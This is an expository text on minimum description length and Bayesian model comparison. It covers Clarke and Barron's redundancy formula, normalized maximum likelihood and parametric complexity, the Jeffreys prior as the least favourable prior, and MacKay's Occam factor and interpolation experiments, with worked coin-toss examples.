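Clarke and Barron also applied the theorem to portfolio selection and hypothesis testing. Haussler and Opper explain that in gambling and finance, the redundancy is how much not knowing the true distribution reduces the expected logarithm of compounded wealth. Suppose one gambler knows that a coin has bias 0.7 and another forecasts with Laplace's rule. Both divide their money between heads and tails in proportion to their forecasts. After 1,000 tosses at even odds, the redundancy of 2.8 nats means the second gambler typically has about one seventeenth of the first gambler's wealth. The second gambler has still multiplied the initial stake enormously, because the logarithm of the first gambler's wealth grows by 82 nats on average, and the second gambler's grows by only 2.8 nats less.

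Hypothesis testing uses the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence to the probability of the data under a fixed alternative θ₀. On average this equals nD(θ‖θ₀) minus the redundancy, where D(θ‖θ₀) is the relative entropy per observation. For the 0.7 coin tested against a fair one, the average is 82.3 − 2.8 = 79.5 nats after 1,000 tosses, but 0.20 nats after ten. The most likely result of ten tosses, seven heads, favours the fair coin by 0.25 nats, but the occasional result of nine or ten heads favours an unknown bias strongly enough to make the average positive.

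*E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) uses the same relation to show that evidence against a false hypothesis grows exponentially with n, apart from the correction for learning the parameters. Its formula omits the term −(d/2) ln(2πe). This omission doesn't affect the exponential rate, but it overstates the correction by 1.42 nats per parameter.

### Data that are not independent

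Clarke and Barron assumed independent observations from a single distribution. Lattimore and Hutter allow each observation to depend on earlier ones and the distribution to change over time. They replace I(θ) with the mean Fisher information Ī_n(θ), which is the expected curvature of the log likelihood of the whole sequence divided by n. For large n, they prove, the redundancy is at most

(d/2) ln(n/(2π)) + ½ ln det Ī_n(θ) + ln(1/w(θ)) + o(1).

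Lattimore and Hutter describe their bound for independent data as the same as the 1990 result, but their bound has 2π where the theorem has 2πe, which makes it looser by d/2 nats. For the Gaussian mean at n = 100, it gives 2.30 nats, while the exact redundancy is 1.81. The bound becomes looser when their proof moves a logarithm inside an average over parameter values near θ. This removes the term S²/(2nI), which is the gain from the likelihood peaking at θ̂ instead of at θ.

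The prior must again be continuous at θ. The relative entropy per observation between θ and nearby parameters must be twice differentiable at θ, with zero slope there. Its second derivatives must also be continuous at θ uniformly in n, so that a quadratic approximation works equally well at every sample size. Finally, the smallest eigenvalue of Ī_n must stay above some fixed positive number for all n, so that the data remain informative in every direction of the parameter space.

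Without this uniform continuity the bound can fail, as a coin-like example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. The probability of a 1 at step n is θ + a_n(θ − ½)², capped at 1, where a_n grows quickly. At θ = ½ the observations are fair coin tosses, and the Fisher information at every step is the ordinary value for a fair coin. But for any other θ the probability of a 1 soon reaches 1, so the range of parameters that fit fair tosses shrinks far faster than n^(−1/2), and the redundancy exceeds the bound by an amount that grows without limit.

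The theorem covers Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. A chain with N states has N(N−1) free transition probabilities, and the leading term of the bound is half that number times ln n, where n is the number of steps. For example, a two-state chain that stays in state A with probability 0.9 and in state B with probability 0.6 spends 80% of its time in A in the long run. With a uniform prior, the bound for 1,000 steps is 6.1 nats, which is the sum of the regret formulas for one coin tossed 800 times and another tossed 200 times. Dependence between observations affects the bound here only through how often each state occurs.

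In linear regression with a known noise level, Ī_n depends on the inputs, which need not come from any distribution. If later inputs stop varying in some direction, its smallest eigenvalue can fall towards zero, and the condition on that eigenvalue then fails. Lattimore and Hutter prove a weaker bound for such cases that replaces ½ ln det Ī_n with (d/2) ln(‖Ī_n‖ + ε), where ‖Ī_n‖ is the largest eigenvalue and ε is any small positive number. This bound still includes ½ ln n for every parameter, although one might expect a direction in which the likelihood is nearly flat to add less.

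## What is stochastic complexity, and why does it contain the Fisher information?

The extra code length in Clarke and Barron's formula depends on the true parameter. With a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses, it is more than twice as large for a coin that always lands tails as for one with bias 0.7. A sender who knows nothing about the coin may prefer a code with the best possible guarantee over all sequences. Stochastic complexity, as Rissanen eventually defined it, is the length of the data under that code.

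### The code with the smallest worst case

The sender chooses a distribution Q before seeing the data, and we judge Q by the sequence on which its regret is largest. The best choice attains the minimax regret,

min over Q of max over x of [−ln Q(x) + ln p(x|θ̂(x))].

This problem involves no true parameter and no prior. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov solved it in 1987. He divided the maximised likelihoods, which add up to more than one, by their sum:

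NML(x) = p(x|θ̂(x))/Cₙ, where Cₙ = Σ p(x|θ̂(x)) over all sequences of length n.

This is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Its regret is ln Cₙ on every sequence, because the maximised likelihood cancels. Barron and colleagues give a short proof that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case regret. The probabilities under any other distribution Q also add up to one, so Q gives some sequence a lower probability than NML does. On that sequence, the regret of Q is above ln Cₙ.

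The constant ln Cₙ is the parametric complexity of the model. Adding it to the best-fit code length gives the stochastic complexity of the data.

For ten coin tosses, Cₙ is a sum over 1,024 sequences. Sequences with the same number of heads have the same maximised likelihood, so they can be grouped into eleven terms. The term for h heads is the number of such sequences times (h/10)^h (1−h/10)^(10−h). The terms for zero to five heads are 1, 0.387, 0.302, 0.267, 0.251 and 0.246, and the terms for six to ten heads equal those for four down to zero. They add up to 4.660, so the parametric complexity is ln 4.660 = 1.539 nats. For seven heads in ten, the stochastic complexity is 6.11 + 1.54 = 7.65 nats.

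### Where the Fisher information comes in

Each of the eleven terms is also the probability that a coin with bias h/10 gives exactly h heads, so that the estimate equals the true bias. If ten tosses always revealed the bias exactly, every term would be 1 and the sum would be 11. If the data carried no information about the bias, the sum would be 1 and there would be no cost of learning.

For large n we can replace the sum by an integral over possible estimates t. The integrand is the probability density of the estimate at t when the true parameter is also t. By the central limit theorem, the estimate is approximately Gaussian around the truth, with covariance matrix (nI)⁻¹. The density of such a Gaussian at its centre is (n/2π)^(d/2) √det I(t). Integrating over t and taking the logarithm gives the expansion that Rissanen proved in 1996:

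ln Cₙ = (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ + o(1).

The Fisher information therefore enters through the height of the Gaussian. Where the data determine the parameter precisely, the estimates cluster around the true value, so the Gaussian is taller and contributes more to the sum.

*Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (Dowty, 2021) explains a gap in this argument. The central limit theorem describes the estimate for a fixed true parameter, but in the integral the parameter changes with the estimate. Rissanen divided the parameter space into small cells, held the parameter fixed within each one and applied the theorem there. This required the Gaussian approximation to hold uniformly across the parameter space, but it did not require independent observations. The integral must also be finite, which often requires restricting the estimates to a closed, bounded set K inside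 the parameter space.

Dowty shows that for exponential families the error is of order 1/n if K has a smooth boundary and the distributions satisfy a smoothness condition, as all continuous distributions do. For exponentially distributed waiting times with an unknown rate, the error is about −1/(12n), which is less than 0.01 nats in magnitude at n = 10.

The coin is discrete, and its parameter space includes both ends, so the formula is less accurate. The integral of 1/√(θ(1−θ)) from 0 to 1 is π, which gives a complexity of

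½ ln(10/2π) + ln π = 1.377 nats

for ten tosses, 0.162 below the exact value. The shortfall comes from the two ends. All heads and all tails each contribute 1 to the exact sum, but the corresponding parts of the integral, for biases within 0.05 of an end, contribute only 0.57 each.

### Counting distinguishable distributions

Balasubramanian interprets the integral as a count. Suppose we have to decide which of two distributions produced n observations. Stein's lemma, a result on hypothesis testing, says that if we keep one kind of error below a fixed probability, the smallest possible probability of the other kind falls roughly like exp(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between the distributions. Two distributions are therefore hard to tell apart when nD is below some constant κ. Near θ the relative entropy is half the squared distance weighted by I(θ), so the parameters that are hard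 to distinguish from θ fill an ellipsoid of volume

(2πκ/n)^(d/2) / [Γ(d/2+1) √det I(θ)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing the parameter space into regions of this volume gives a number of regions proportional to n^(d/2) ∫ √det I(θ) dθ. Its logarithm agrees with Rissanen's expansion up to a constant that depends only on d and κ.

For a coin tossed n times, the range of biases from 0 to 1 is π√n standard errors long, if we measure each part of it with the standard error that applies there. That is 9.9 standard errors for ten tosses and 99 for a thousand. The leading terms of Rissanen's expansion correspond to regions √(2π) ≈ 2.5 standard errors wide, so we can distinguish about four biases with ten tosses and about forty with a thousand. The number of distinguishable values of each parameter grows as √n, and the logarithm of √n is the ½ log n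 that each parameter adds to the stochastic complexity.

Two models with the same number of parameters can have different values of the integral. Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) compares two laws from psychophysics that relate the intensity y of a sensation to the strength x of a stimulus. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x+b), both with Gaussian noise. Each has two free parameters, but Stevens's law can fit many more data patterns well, so it has greater parametric complexity and a greater risk of overfitting.

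The volume undercounts the distinguishable distributions when some directions in parameter space are short. *Far from Asymptopia* (2023) points out that a direction less than one standard error long adds nothing to what the data can distinguish, yet its length still multiplies the volume. Suppose we give the coin model a second parameter whose whole range is 0.1 standard errors at n = 1,000. The number of distinguishable distributions stays near forty, but the formula multiplies it by 0.1/2.5 and gives fewer than two. Since lengths grow like √n, the second parameter would need about 600 times as much data to span one region.

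Balasubramanian uses the same count to derive a prior. He gives equal weight to every region of indistinguishable distributions, which makes the prior density proportional to √det I(θ). This is the Jeffreys prior, which he interprets as uniform over distributions rather than over parameter values. For the coin, it puts 20% of its weight on biases below 0.1 and only 6% on biases between 0.45 and 0.55, although both intervals have length 0.1.

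### The least favourable prior

The Jeffreys prior also solves a worst-case problem for redundancy. Suppose an opponent draws the true parameter from a prior w, and the sender knows w but not the draw. The sender minimises average redundancy by using the evidence under w as the code. This minimum equals the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which measures how much information the data are expected to provide about the parameter. The opponent does best by choosing the prior that maximises it, called the least favourable prior.

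Information theorists had already studied this maximum in another setting. If we regard θ as a message, the data as a noisy signal and the model as the channel between them, the largest mutual information is the channel's capacity. Barron and colleagues credit Davisson and others with the result that capacity equals the minimax redundancy. This means that the extra code length due to not knowing the parameter, in the worst case, equals the most information the data can provide about it. Capacity cannot be larger than the minimax redundancy, since an average over parameters never exceeds the maximum. It cannot be smaller because, under the least favourable prior, every parameter value with positive weight has the same redundancy and no other value has a higher one. Otherwise, shifting weight towards values with higher redundancy would increase the mutual information. The evidence under that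 prior therefore has a maximum redundancy equal to its average, which is the capacity.

For large samples, Clarke and Barron's formula shows which prior is least favourable. Let V = ∫ √det I(θ) dθ, and let J = √det I/V be the density of the Jeffreys prior. Averaging the formula over a prior w gives

(d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ln V − D(w‖J) + o(1).

Only the relative entropy D(w‖J) depends on w, and it is zero when w is the Jeffreys prior and positive otherwise. Clarke and Wasserman (1993) outline this variational argument in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, and Clarke and Barron (1994) prove the result in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*. For the coin, the asymptotic Bayes risk is D = 0.145 nats lower under the uniform prior than under the Jeffreys prior.

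With the Jeffreys prior, the redundancy after 1,000 tosses is about 3.18 nats for any bias not too close to 0 or 1. With a uniform prior, it ranges from 2.73 nats for a fair coin to about 4.3 nats for a bias of 0.01. The Jeffreys prior gives slightly higher redundancy for nearly fair coins but removes most of the extra redundancy that the uniform prior gives when the bias is near 0 or 1.

The Jeffreys prior is least favourable only asymptotically. For a single toss, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on a bias of 0 and half on a bias of 1, so the toss reveals which one the opponent drew. At any finite n, the least favourable prior typically puts all its weight on separate points. As n grows, the points become denser and their distribution approaches the Jeffreys prior.

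Bayesian statisticians use the same maximisation to choose "reference priors", which are meant to let the data contribute as much information as possible. Berger, Bernardo and Sun credit Clarke and Barron with establishing conditions under which this produces the Jeffreys prior. *From Bayesian Asymptotics* (2025) treats the Jeffreys prior as the best distribution of input signals for large radio systems with many antennas.

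A prior that maximises information about all the parameters together can be a bad choice for estimating one quantity. Clarke and Wasserman mention the example of estimating the sum of the squares of several unknown means, each observed once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The Jeffreys prior is flat in this model. Each squared observation overestimates the squared mean by 1 on average, and averaging over the posterior under the flat prior adds another 1. With 100 means, the Bayesian estimate of the sum is therefore too high by 200 on average.

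### Evidence under the Jeffreys prior compared with NML

The regret of the evidence contains the terms ½ ln det I(θ̂) + ln(1/w(θ̂)). When w is the Jeffreys prior, the Fisher information cancels and the regret becomes

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ + o(1),

which no longer depends on θ̂ and equals Rissanen's expansion of ln Cₙ. The evidence under the Jeffreys prior therefore has nearly the same code length as NML, provided that the best fit is in the interior. For ten tosses the regrets are as follows:

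| Heads in ten tosses | Evidence, uniform prior (nats) | Evidence, Jeffreys prior (nats) | NML (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 4 or 6 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 3 or 7 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 2 or 8 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 1 or 9 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| 0 or 10 | 2.40 | 1.74 | 1.54 |

The regret under the Jeffreys prior is almost constant except in the last row. Its average over data drawn from the Jeffreys mixture is 1.527 nats, only 0.012 below the NML value.

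The code based on the Jeffreys prior has a good worst case, and Barron and colleagues use a general inequality to show that no other code is much shorter on most data. Let M be the evidence under the Jeffreys prior and Q any other code fixed before seeing the data. When the data are drawn from M, the probability that Q saves more than c nats is below e^(−c). Since M is an average over parameters, the probability under a single parameter value can exceed e^(−c/2) only for values whose total Jeffreys weight is below e^(−c/2). With c = 10, Q has less than a 0.7% chance of saving more than ten nats, except for parameter values with less than 0.7% of the weight. Unlike Rissanen's 1984 bound, this one keeps the constant terms, so it limits how far any code can improve on them.

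### Repairing the prior at the boundary

The match fails when the best fit is at the edge of the parameter space. After n tails in a row, the estimated bias is 0 and half of the likelihood curve is missing, because the bias cannot be negative. On a scale where the Fisher information is constant, the remaining half is wider than the Gaussian approximation by a factor of √2. The evidence is therefore 1/√2 times the Gaussian estimate, which raises the regret by ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats, and this excess does not shrink as n grows.

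Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, corrected the Jeffreys prior for coins and many-sided dice by putting extra weight near the boundary. For 1,000 tosses, putting 2% of the weight on a bias of 0.001 and 2% on 0.999, and leaving 96% with the Jeffreys prior, lowers the largest regret from 4.03 to 3.73 nats. The largest regret of NML is 3.70. Extra weight at exactly 0 would help only with sequences that contain no heads, but sequences with one or two heads also have slightly too much regret. The modified priors depend on n and approach the Jeffreys prior as n grows, because the extra weight needed goes to zero.

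Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, extend these results to other models. For exponential families, the Jeffreys prior needs no correction if the best fit stays in a closed, bounded set inside the parameter space. For best fits near the edge in one-parameter families, they rescale the prior according to how much of the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation lies within the permitted range. That share is close to one in the interior and typically falls to one half at the edge.

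Outside exponential families, the Jeffreys prior can fail even in the interior. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the observed log likelihood, while the Jeffreys prior uses its expected value, the Fisher information. If Î is the observed curvature per observation at the best fit, the regret contains an extra term,

½ ln [det Î/det I(θ̂)].

In an exponential family the two curvatures are equal at the best fit, so this term is zero. In other models it is usually small for data drawn from the model, but minimax regret is the worst case over all sequences, including those the model is unlikely to produce.

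Suppose that in each round, with probability one half, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and records the result, and otherwise records a blank. Only tosses carry information about the bias, so the Fisher information per round is half that of a toss. If the record contains no blanks, the observed curvature is twice the Fisher information, and the regret is ½ ln 2 nats too high for any n. Such records are extremely rare under the model, so they hardly affect the redundancy.

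Takeuchi and Barron prove that no prior restricted to the original family repairs this in general. They instead enlarge the family slightly by adding tilted versions of its distributions, each multiplied by an exponential factor that favours data whose observed curvature differs from the Fisher information. These tilted distributions get a small share of the prior. In the example, adding other probabilities of tossing the coin is enough. For a record of n tosses without blanks, a tossing probability near one gives a log-likelihood almost n ln 2 nats higher than a probability of one half does. Including such probabilities therefore makes up the ½ ln 2 shortfall once n is large, even if their prior weight is tiny.

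### NML as a mixture and as a forecaster

These repairs are approximate, and for small samples an exact match with NML may require negative weights. Barron, Roos and Watanabe give an example in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, with one observation and three possible outcomes. The model contains the distributions (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Every outcome has a maximised likelihood of 1/2, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. The only weights that reproduce these probabilities are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3, so no ordinary prior on this model could produce them.

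For n coin tosses, n + 1 different biases are always enough for an exact representation if negative weights are allowed. When Barron, Roos and Watanabe spaced the biases evenly, they needed negative weights at n = 10 and above. When they spaced them by the quantiles of the Jeffreys prior, the weights were positive and nearly equal, except for larger ones at the ends, so the boundary correction also appears in the exact solution.

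To encode a sequence symbol by symbol, a sender must forecast each observation, and a mixture makes this easier. Forecasting directly from NML means summing over all possible continuations, and the answer depends on how long the sequence will be. After one head, the NML probability of a second is 0.800 if the sender plans two tosses and 0.795 if the sender plans three. The evidence under the Jeffreys prior gives 0.750 in both cases. Hedayati and Bartlett (2012), in *The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation*, show that a Bayesian forecaster can be exactly optimal only with the Jeffreys prior, and that when it is, the NML forecasts don't depend on the planned length. Barron, Roos and Watanabe count only three such cases among one-parameter exponential families.

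### The changing meaning of "stochastic complexity"

*Stochastic complexity and modeling* (Rissanen, 1986) defined stochastic complexity as the fewest binary digits that can encode the data with the help of the chosen models, but did not specify which code to use. According to Grünwald, Rissanen brought Bayesian mixtures into the theory in 1987, and for about a decade stochastic complexity usually meant the code length given by the evidence. Rissanen connected his theory to Shtarkov's code only in 1996. Two years later, Barron and colleagues used the term for the NML code length and introduced the term parametric complexity for its excess over the code length of the best fit. *Some notes on Rissanen's stochastic complexity* (Qian and Künsch, 1998) derived another version from two-part codes, in which the Fisher information sets the precision of the parameters.

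The evidence and NML can give different code lengths even for large samples. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the code length from the Jeffreys evidence is within 0.02 nats of the NML code length, but the one from the evidence with a uniform prior is about 0.4 nats shorter. This difference remains however large the sample, because the uniform prior gives more weight to a bias of 0.7 than the Jeffreys prior does.

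## How does MacKay's evidence penalise parameters?

Unlike the NML code, MacKay's approach uses a prior and treats it as part of the model, so two models with the same likelihood but different priors count as different models. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) showed neural network researchers how the evidence ranks such models and penalises unnecessary parameters without an added penalty term. He credits the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had developed it for reconstructing images from noisy data. Gull and Skilling's *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual* (1999) describes their software for such reconstructions.

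Fitting a model and comparing models are separate steps. To fit one model, a statistician multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by the evidence, which gives the posterior distribution of the parameters. The evidence is only a normalising constant here, and most people ignore it. To compare models, the statistician applies Bayes' theorem again, and each model's posterior probability is proportional to its evidence times its prior probability. If the models have equal prior probabilities, the one with the highest evidence is the most probable and also gives the shortest code for the data.

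### The Occam factor

In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) explains the penalty with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One model adds a fixed integer to each number to get the next. Another replaces each number x with cx³ + dx² + e to get the next, where c, d and e are fractions. Both fit the sequence perfectly, the first by adding 4 and the second with c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11.

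The adding model has two parameters, the start and the step. If each can be any integer from −50 to 50, one setting in 10,201 gives the data, so the evidence is about 0.0001. The cubic model needs a start and three fractions, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Some fractions are equal, such as −1/11 and −2/22, and after allowing for this MacKay finds an evidence of 2.5 × 10^(−12). Both models have a best-fit likelihood of 1, so the odds of forty million to one for the adding model come entirely from the difference in the share of settings that give the data.

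That share is the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. With one continuous parameter, the posterior usually has a narrow peak at the most probable value θ*. The integral that defines the evidence is then roughly the height of the peak times its width Δθ:

M(x) ≈ p(x|θ*) × w(θ*)Δθ.

The first factor is the best-fit likelihood and the second is the Occam factor. If the prior is uniform over a range Δ₀, its density is 1/Δ₀ and the Occam factor is Δθ/Δ₀, the posterior width divided by the prior width. For a Gaussian peak, Δθ is √(2π) ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, the width of a rectangle with the same height and area as the peak. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior for the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.0145, so Δθ is 0.036. The uniform prior has a range of 1, so the Occam factor is also 0.036. Its negative logarithm is 3.3 nats,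 the same as the regret from the large-sample formula.

The penalty for each parameter depends on the width of the prior as well as the amount of data. Making the prior ten times as wide adds 2.3 nats per parameter to the code length, the same as a hundredfold increase in n. If the prior is uniform over an infinite range, the Occam factor is zero, so MacKay insists on priors that integrate to one when comparing models. He uses the evidence to compare different priors, just as he uses it to compare likelihoods, and does not look for a single correct prior.

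### From one parameter to many

With d parameters, the peak is a d-dimensional Gaussian and its volume replaces the width:

M(x) ≈ p(x|θ*) × w(θ*) (2π)^(d/2) / √det A.

Here A is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at θ*. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian, so, as MacKay points out, anyone who has computed error bars for the parameters has everything needed to evaluate the formula.

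In large samples from a regular model, the curvature of the log likelihood grows in proportion to n, while the curvature of the log prior stays fixed. A is therefore close to nI(θ̂), and θ* is close to θ̂. The table shows this substitution term by term.

| Factor in the evidence | Contribution to the code length | Contribution in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit likelihood | minus its logarithm | minus the log likelihood at θ̂ |
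| Prior density w(θ*) | ln(1/w(θ*)) | ln(1/w(θ̂)) |
| (2π)^(d/2) | −(d/2) ln 2π | −(d/2) ln 2π |
| 1/√det A | ½ ln det A | (d/2) ln n + ½ ln det I(θ̂) |

The last three rows add up to (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ½ ln det I(θ̂) + ln(1/w(θ̂)), which is the regret of the evidence. Grünwald and Roos give this regret in the same form for exponential families. It exceeds the redundancy in Clarke and Barron's theorem by the usual d/2.

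Before the substitution, MacKay's formula is more specific to the data, because the matrix A contains the observed curvature instead of its average, the Fisher information. Balasubramanian writes the difference between the two as a separate term of the code length, ½ ln[det Î/det I(θ̂)], which is the same term that raised the regret for the record of coin tosses without blanks. The matrix A also includes the curvature of the prior, which matters when there are few data.

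In linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian, so MacKay's formula is exact for any n. For example, suppose the unknown mean has a standard normal prior, the noise has variance 1 and the only observation is 1. The exact code length is 1.516 nats. MacKay's formula, with A = 2 and θ* = ½, also gives 1.516, while the large-sample formula gives 1.419.

### The effective number of parameters

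MacKay's main example is interpolation, or fitting a curve through noisy points. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as powers of x or evenly spaced bumps. The noise is Gaussian, and in the simplest version each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α, where α is the prior precision. A very large α makes the curve too flat to fit the data, and a very small α makes it follow the noise.

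Let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of minus the log likelihood for the whole data set. Each s_i measures how strongly the data determine one direction in parameter space. In that direction the prior has a standard deviation of 1/√α and the posterior has one of 1/√(s_i + α). Inserting the Gaussian prior into the formula for the evidence gives

−ln M(x) = −ln p(x|θ*) + (α/2)|θ*|² + ½ Σ ln(1 + s_i/α).

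The last term sums, over each direction in parameter space, the logarithm of the ratio of prior width to posterior width. The middle term is larger when the fitted weights are far from zero.

To find the α with the highest evidence, we differentiate with respect to α. The weights θ* already minimise the sum of the first two terms, so the change in θ* contributes nothing. The derivative is

½|θ*|² − (1/2α) Σ s_i/(s_i + α),

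and setting it to zero gives

α|θ*|² = γ, where γ = Σ s_i/(s_i + α).

MacKay, following Gull, calls γ the number of good parameter measurements, or the effective number of parameters. A direction counts as almost one if the data determine it much more strongly than the prior, and as almost zero in the opposite case. For four parameters and α = 1, the sums might look like this:

| Eigenvalue s_i | Contribution to γ | Penalty ½ ln(1 + s_i/α) (nats) |
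|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.308 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.199 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Total | 2.41 | 3.86 |

The fourth parameter adds almost nothing to the penalty, because its posterior is nearly as wide as its prior. Ten times as much data of the same kind would multiply every eigenvalue by ten and raise the penalty by 3.15 nats. If each of the four parameters added ½ ln 10, the rise would be 4.61 nats. At fixed α, the slope of the penalty against ln n is exactly γ/2, so the (d/2) ln n term appears only once the data determine every direction and γ is close to d.

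The condition α|θ*|² = γ also gives an estimate of the prior variance, |θ*|²/γ, which is the sum of squared weights divided by the number of weights that the data determine. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay shows what can go wrong with a different count. Four objects have readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. The best α is 0.124, and the prior shrinks the estimates to 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5. Adding four unmeasured objects doesn't change γ or the original four estimates, because the new objects' eigenvalues are zero.

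A rival method averages over α first and then takes the parameter values with the highest posterior density. In effect, it counts every parameter, measured or not. For four objects, its estimates are almost the same as before, but when the four unmeasured objects are included, they shrink to about 0.04, with error bars of 0.11. These estimates are at the true peak of the posterior, but in many dimensions the region around the peak can contain very little of the probability.

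If the noise level is unknown, maximising the evidence estimates that too. The squared errors around the true curve, divided by the noise variance, sum to n on average. A fitted curve also fits some of the noise, which lowers the sum by about one for each parameter that the data determine. The usual least-squares correction therefore chooses the noise variance that makes the sum n − d. MacKay obtains n − γ instead, because parameters held in place by the prior don't fit any noise.

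Choosing α from the data seems to mean choosing the prior after seeing the results, and MacKay was uneasy about this at first. A full Bayesian analysis would give α its own prior and average over α. Using the single best value instead is a good approximation when the evidence has a sharp peak in α. The uncertainty in ln α is about √(2/γ), so the peak is sharp only if γ is well above one. With γ = 2.41, α would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

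### The interpolation experiment

MacKay tried the method on two artificial data sets. Data set X has 37 points from a curve with abrupt changes of slope, and data set Y comes from a much smoother curve. He fixed the noise at its true level, chose α separately for each model and computed the log evidence. The data are continuous, so the log evidence is the logarithm of a density, and only differences between models are meaningful.

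| Model | Log evidence, X (nats) | Log evidence, Y (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 | 23.8 |
| Gaussian radial basis functions | −28.8 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy radial basis functions | −18.9 | 25.7 |
| Splines, p = 2 | −9.5 | 8.2 |
| Splines, p = 3 | −5.6 | 19.8 |
| Splines, p = 4 (cubic splines) | −13.2 | 22.1 |
| Splines, p = 5 | −24.9 | 21.8 |
| Splines, p = 6 | −35.8 | 20.4 |
| Hermite functions | −66 | 42.2 |
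| Neural networks | −12.6 | 25.7 |

For the polynomials, the evidence rises steeply as terms are added, because a polynomial with too few terms misfits every point and the loss grows in proportion to n. Past the best number of terms it falls gently, since each unneeded term adds only about the logarithm of n to the loss. The best polynomial has 11 coefficients on data set Y and 38 on data set X, which is one more than X has points. This doesn't mean the penalty failed on X. Polynomials are a poor model for a curve with corners, and even the best one is 41 nats behind the best spline.

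The splines differ in their priors. MacKay wrote each curve as a sum of sine and cosine waves and gave the coefficients at frequency h a prior variance proportional to 1/h^p, so a higher p means a smoother curve. The evidence is highest at p = 3 for the data with corners and at p = 4 for the smooth data. Cubic splines, a standard choice, are 7.6 nats behind in log evidence on data set X, which is odds of about 2,000 to one against them.

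The neural networks did fairly well on both sets with only 25 and 19 parameters, but for them the Gaussian formula is an approximation, and it covers a single peak of the posterior. Renumbering a network's hidden units doesn't change its curve, so a network with eight hidden units, like the one for data set X, has at least 8! = 40,320 equal peaks in its posterior. MacKay multiplies the evidence by the number of such copies, which for renumbering alone adds 10.6 nats to its logarithm. He tested the approach further in a companion paper, on networks that model a robot arm.

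On data set Y, the evidence favoured the Hermite functions, which are polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian curve, by 15 nats, or odds of more than three million to one. MacKay had generated the data from a Hermite function with three coefficients, and the evidence was highest for three. Averaged over parameter values drawn from its prior and the data sets they generate, the true model's log evidence exceeds any fixed rival's by the relative entropy between the two evidence distributions. Relative entropy is never negative, so we can generally expect the true model to have the higher evidence. If the actual parameter values are untypical of the true model's prior, however, a false model can have the higher evidence until enough data arrive. MacKay thinks this explains a case in which Skilling found that a flexible model had higher evidence than the true one.

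### Why extra basis functions can be free

A radial basis function is a bump of fixed shape and width, and the model spaces these bumps evenly along the x-axis. MacKay increased their number well past the number of data points. Beyond about 50 bumps, the evidence levelled off. His explanation is that more bumps of the same width do not let the model produce substantially new curves. The width limits how fast the curve can vary, and closely spaced bumps can already produce nearly every curve within that limit.

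The simplest case is a model with one bump to which we add an exact copy. Only the sum of the two weights affects the curve. If the original weight has prior variance 1/α and we give each of the two weights variance 1/(2α), their sum has the same prior as before, so the evidence is the same for every data set. The eigenvalue s becomes 2s and 0, and the prior precision becomes 2α. The penalty is therefore ½ ln(1 + 2s/(2α)) + 0 = ½ ln(1 + s/α), the same as with one bump, whereas a penalty of ½ ln n per parameter would rise by ½ ln n. Even if each weight keeps the original variance of 1/α, the evidence penalty rises by less than ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats.

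Each extra polynomial term, by contrast, adds a shape that oscillates faster than the earlier ones, and under MacKay's prior its coefficient varies as widely as the others, so the model spreads its probability over more data sets, with less on each. The splines show both patterns. The penalty increased as MacKay added frequencies for p = 0 and p = 1 but not for p = 3 and above, and p = 2 was close to the borderline. When p is above 1, the prior variances of all the frequencies have a finite sum, so the high frequencies together can change the curve only slightly. MacKay could therefore use spline models with infinitely many coefficients and still get a finite penalty.

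### MacKay on description length

MacKay knew that minus the log evidence is a code length, but he wrote, "I can see no advantage in MDL." He argued that every practical description-length method has to approximate the ideal code length anyway, so he recommended approximating the evidence directly.

MacKay repeats this judgement in his 2003 chapter, though he finds description length useful for teaching. He notes that in a two-part code with the best precision, the message that encodes the parameters is almost exactly as long as minus the log of the Occam factor. For the coin tossed 1,000 times, encoding the bias takes 3.0 nats and rounding it adds 0.5, while minus the log of the Occam factor is 3.3 nats.

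The small excess comes from the spare strings of a two-part code, and a scheme by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp recovers it. The sender uses the random bits of a second message to pick a parameter value from the posterior. After decoding the data, the receiver can compute the same posterior and work out which bits led to that choice, so the second message is sent without adding to the length. In the ten-toss example with nine candidate biases, suppose the sender picks 0.7. The two-part message takes 8.31 nats, but 0.7 has posterior probability 0.29, so the choice carries 1.23 nats of the second message. The net length is 7.08 nats, exactly that of the mixture.

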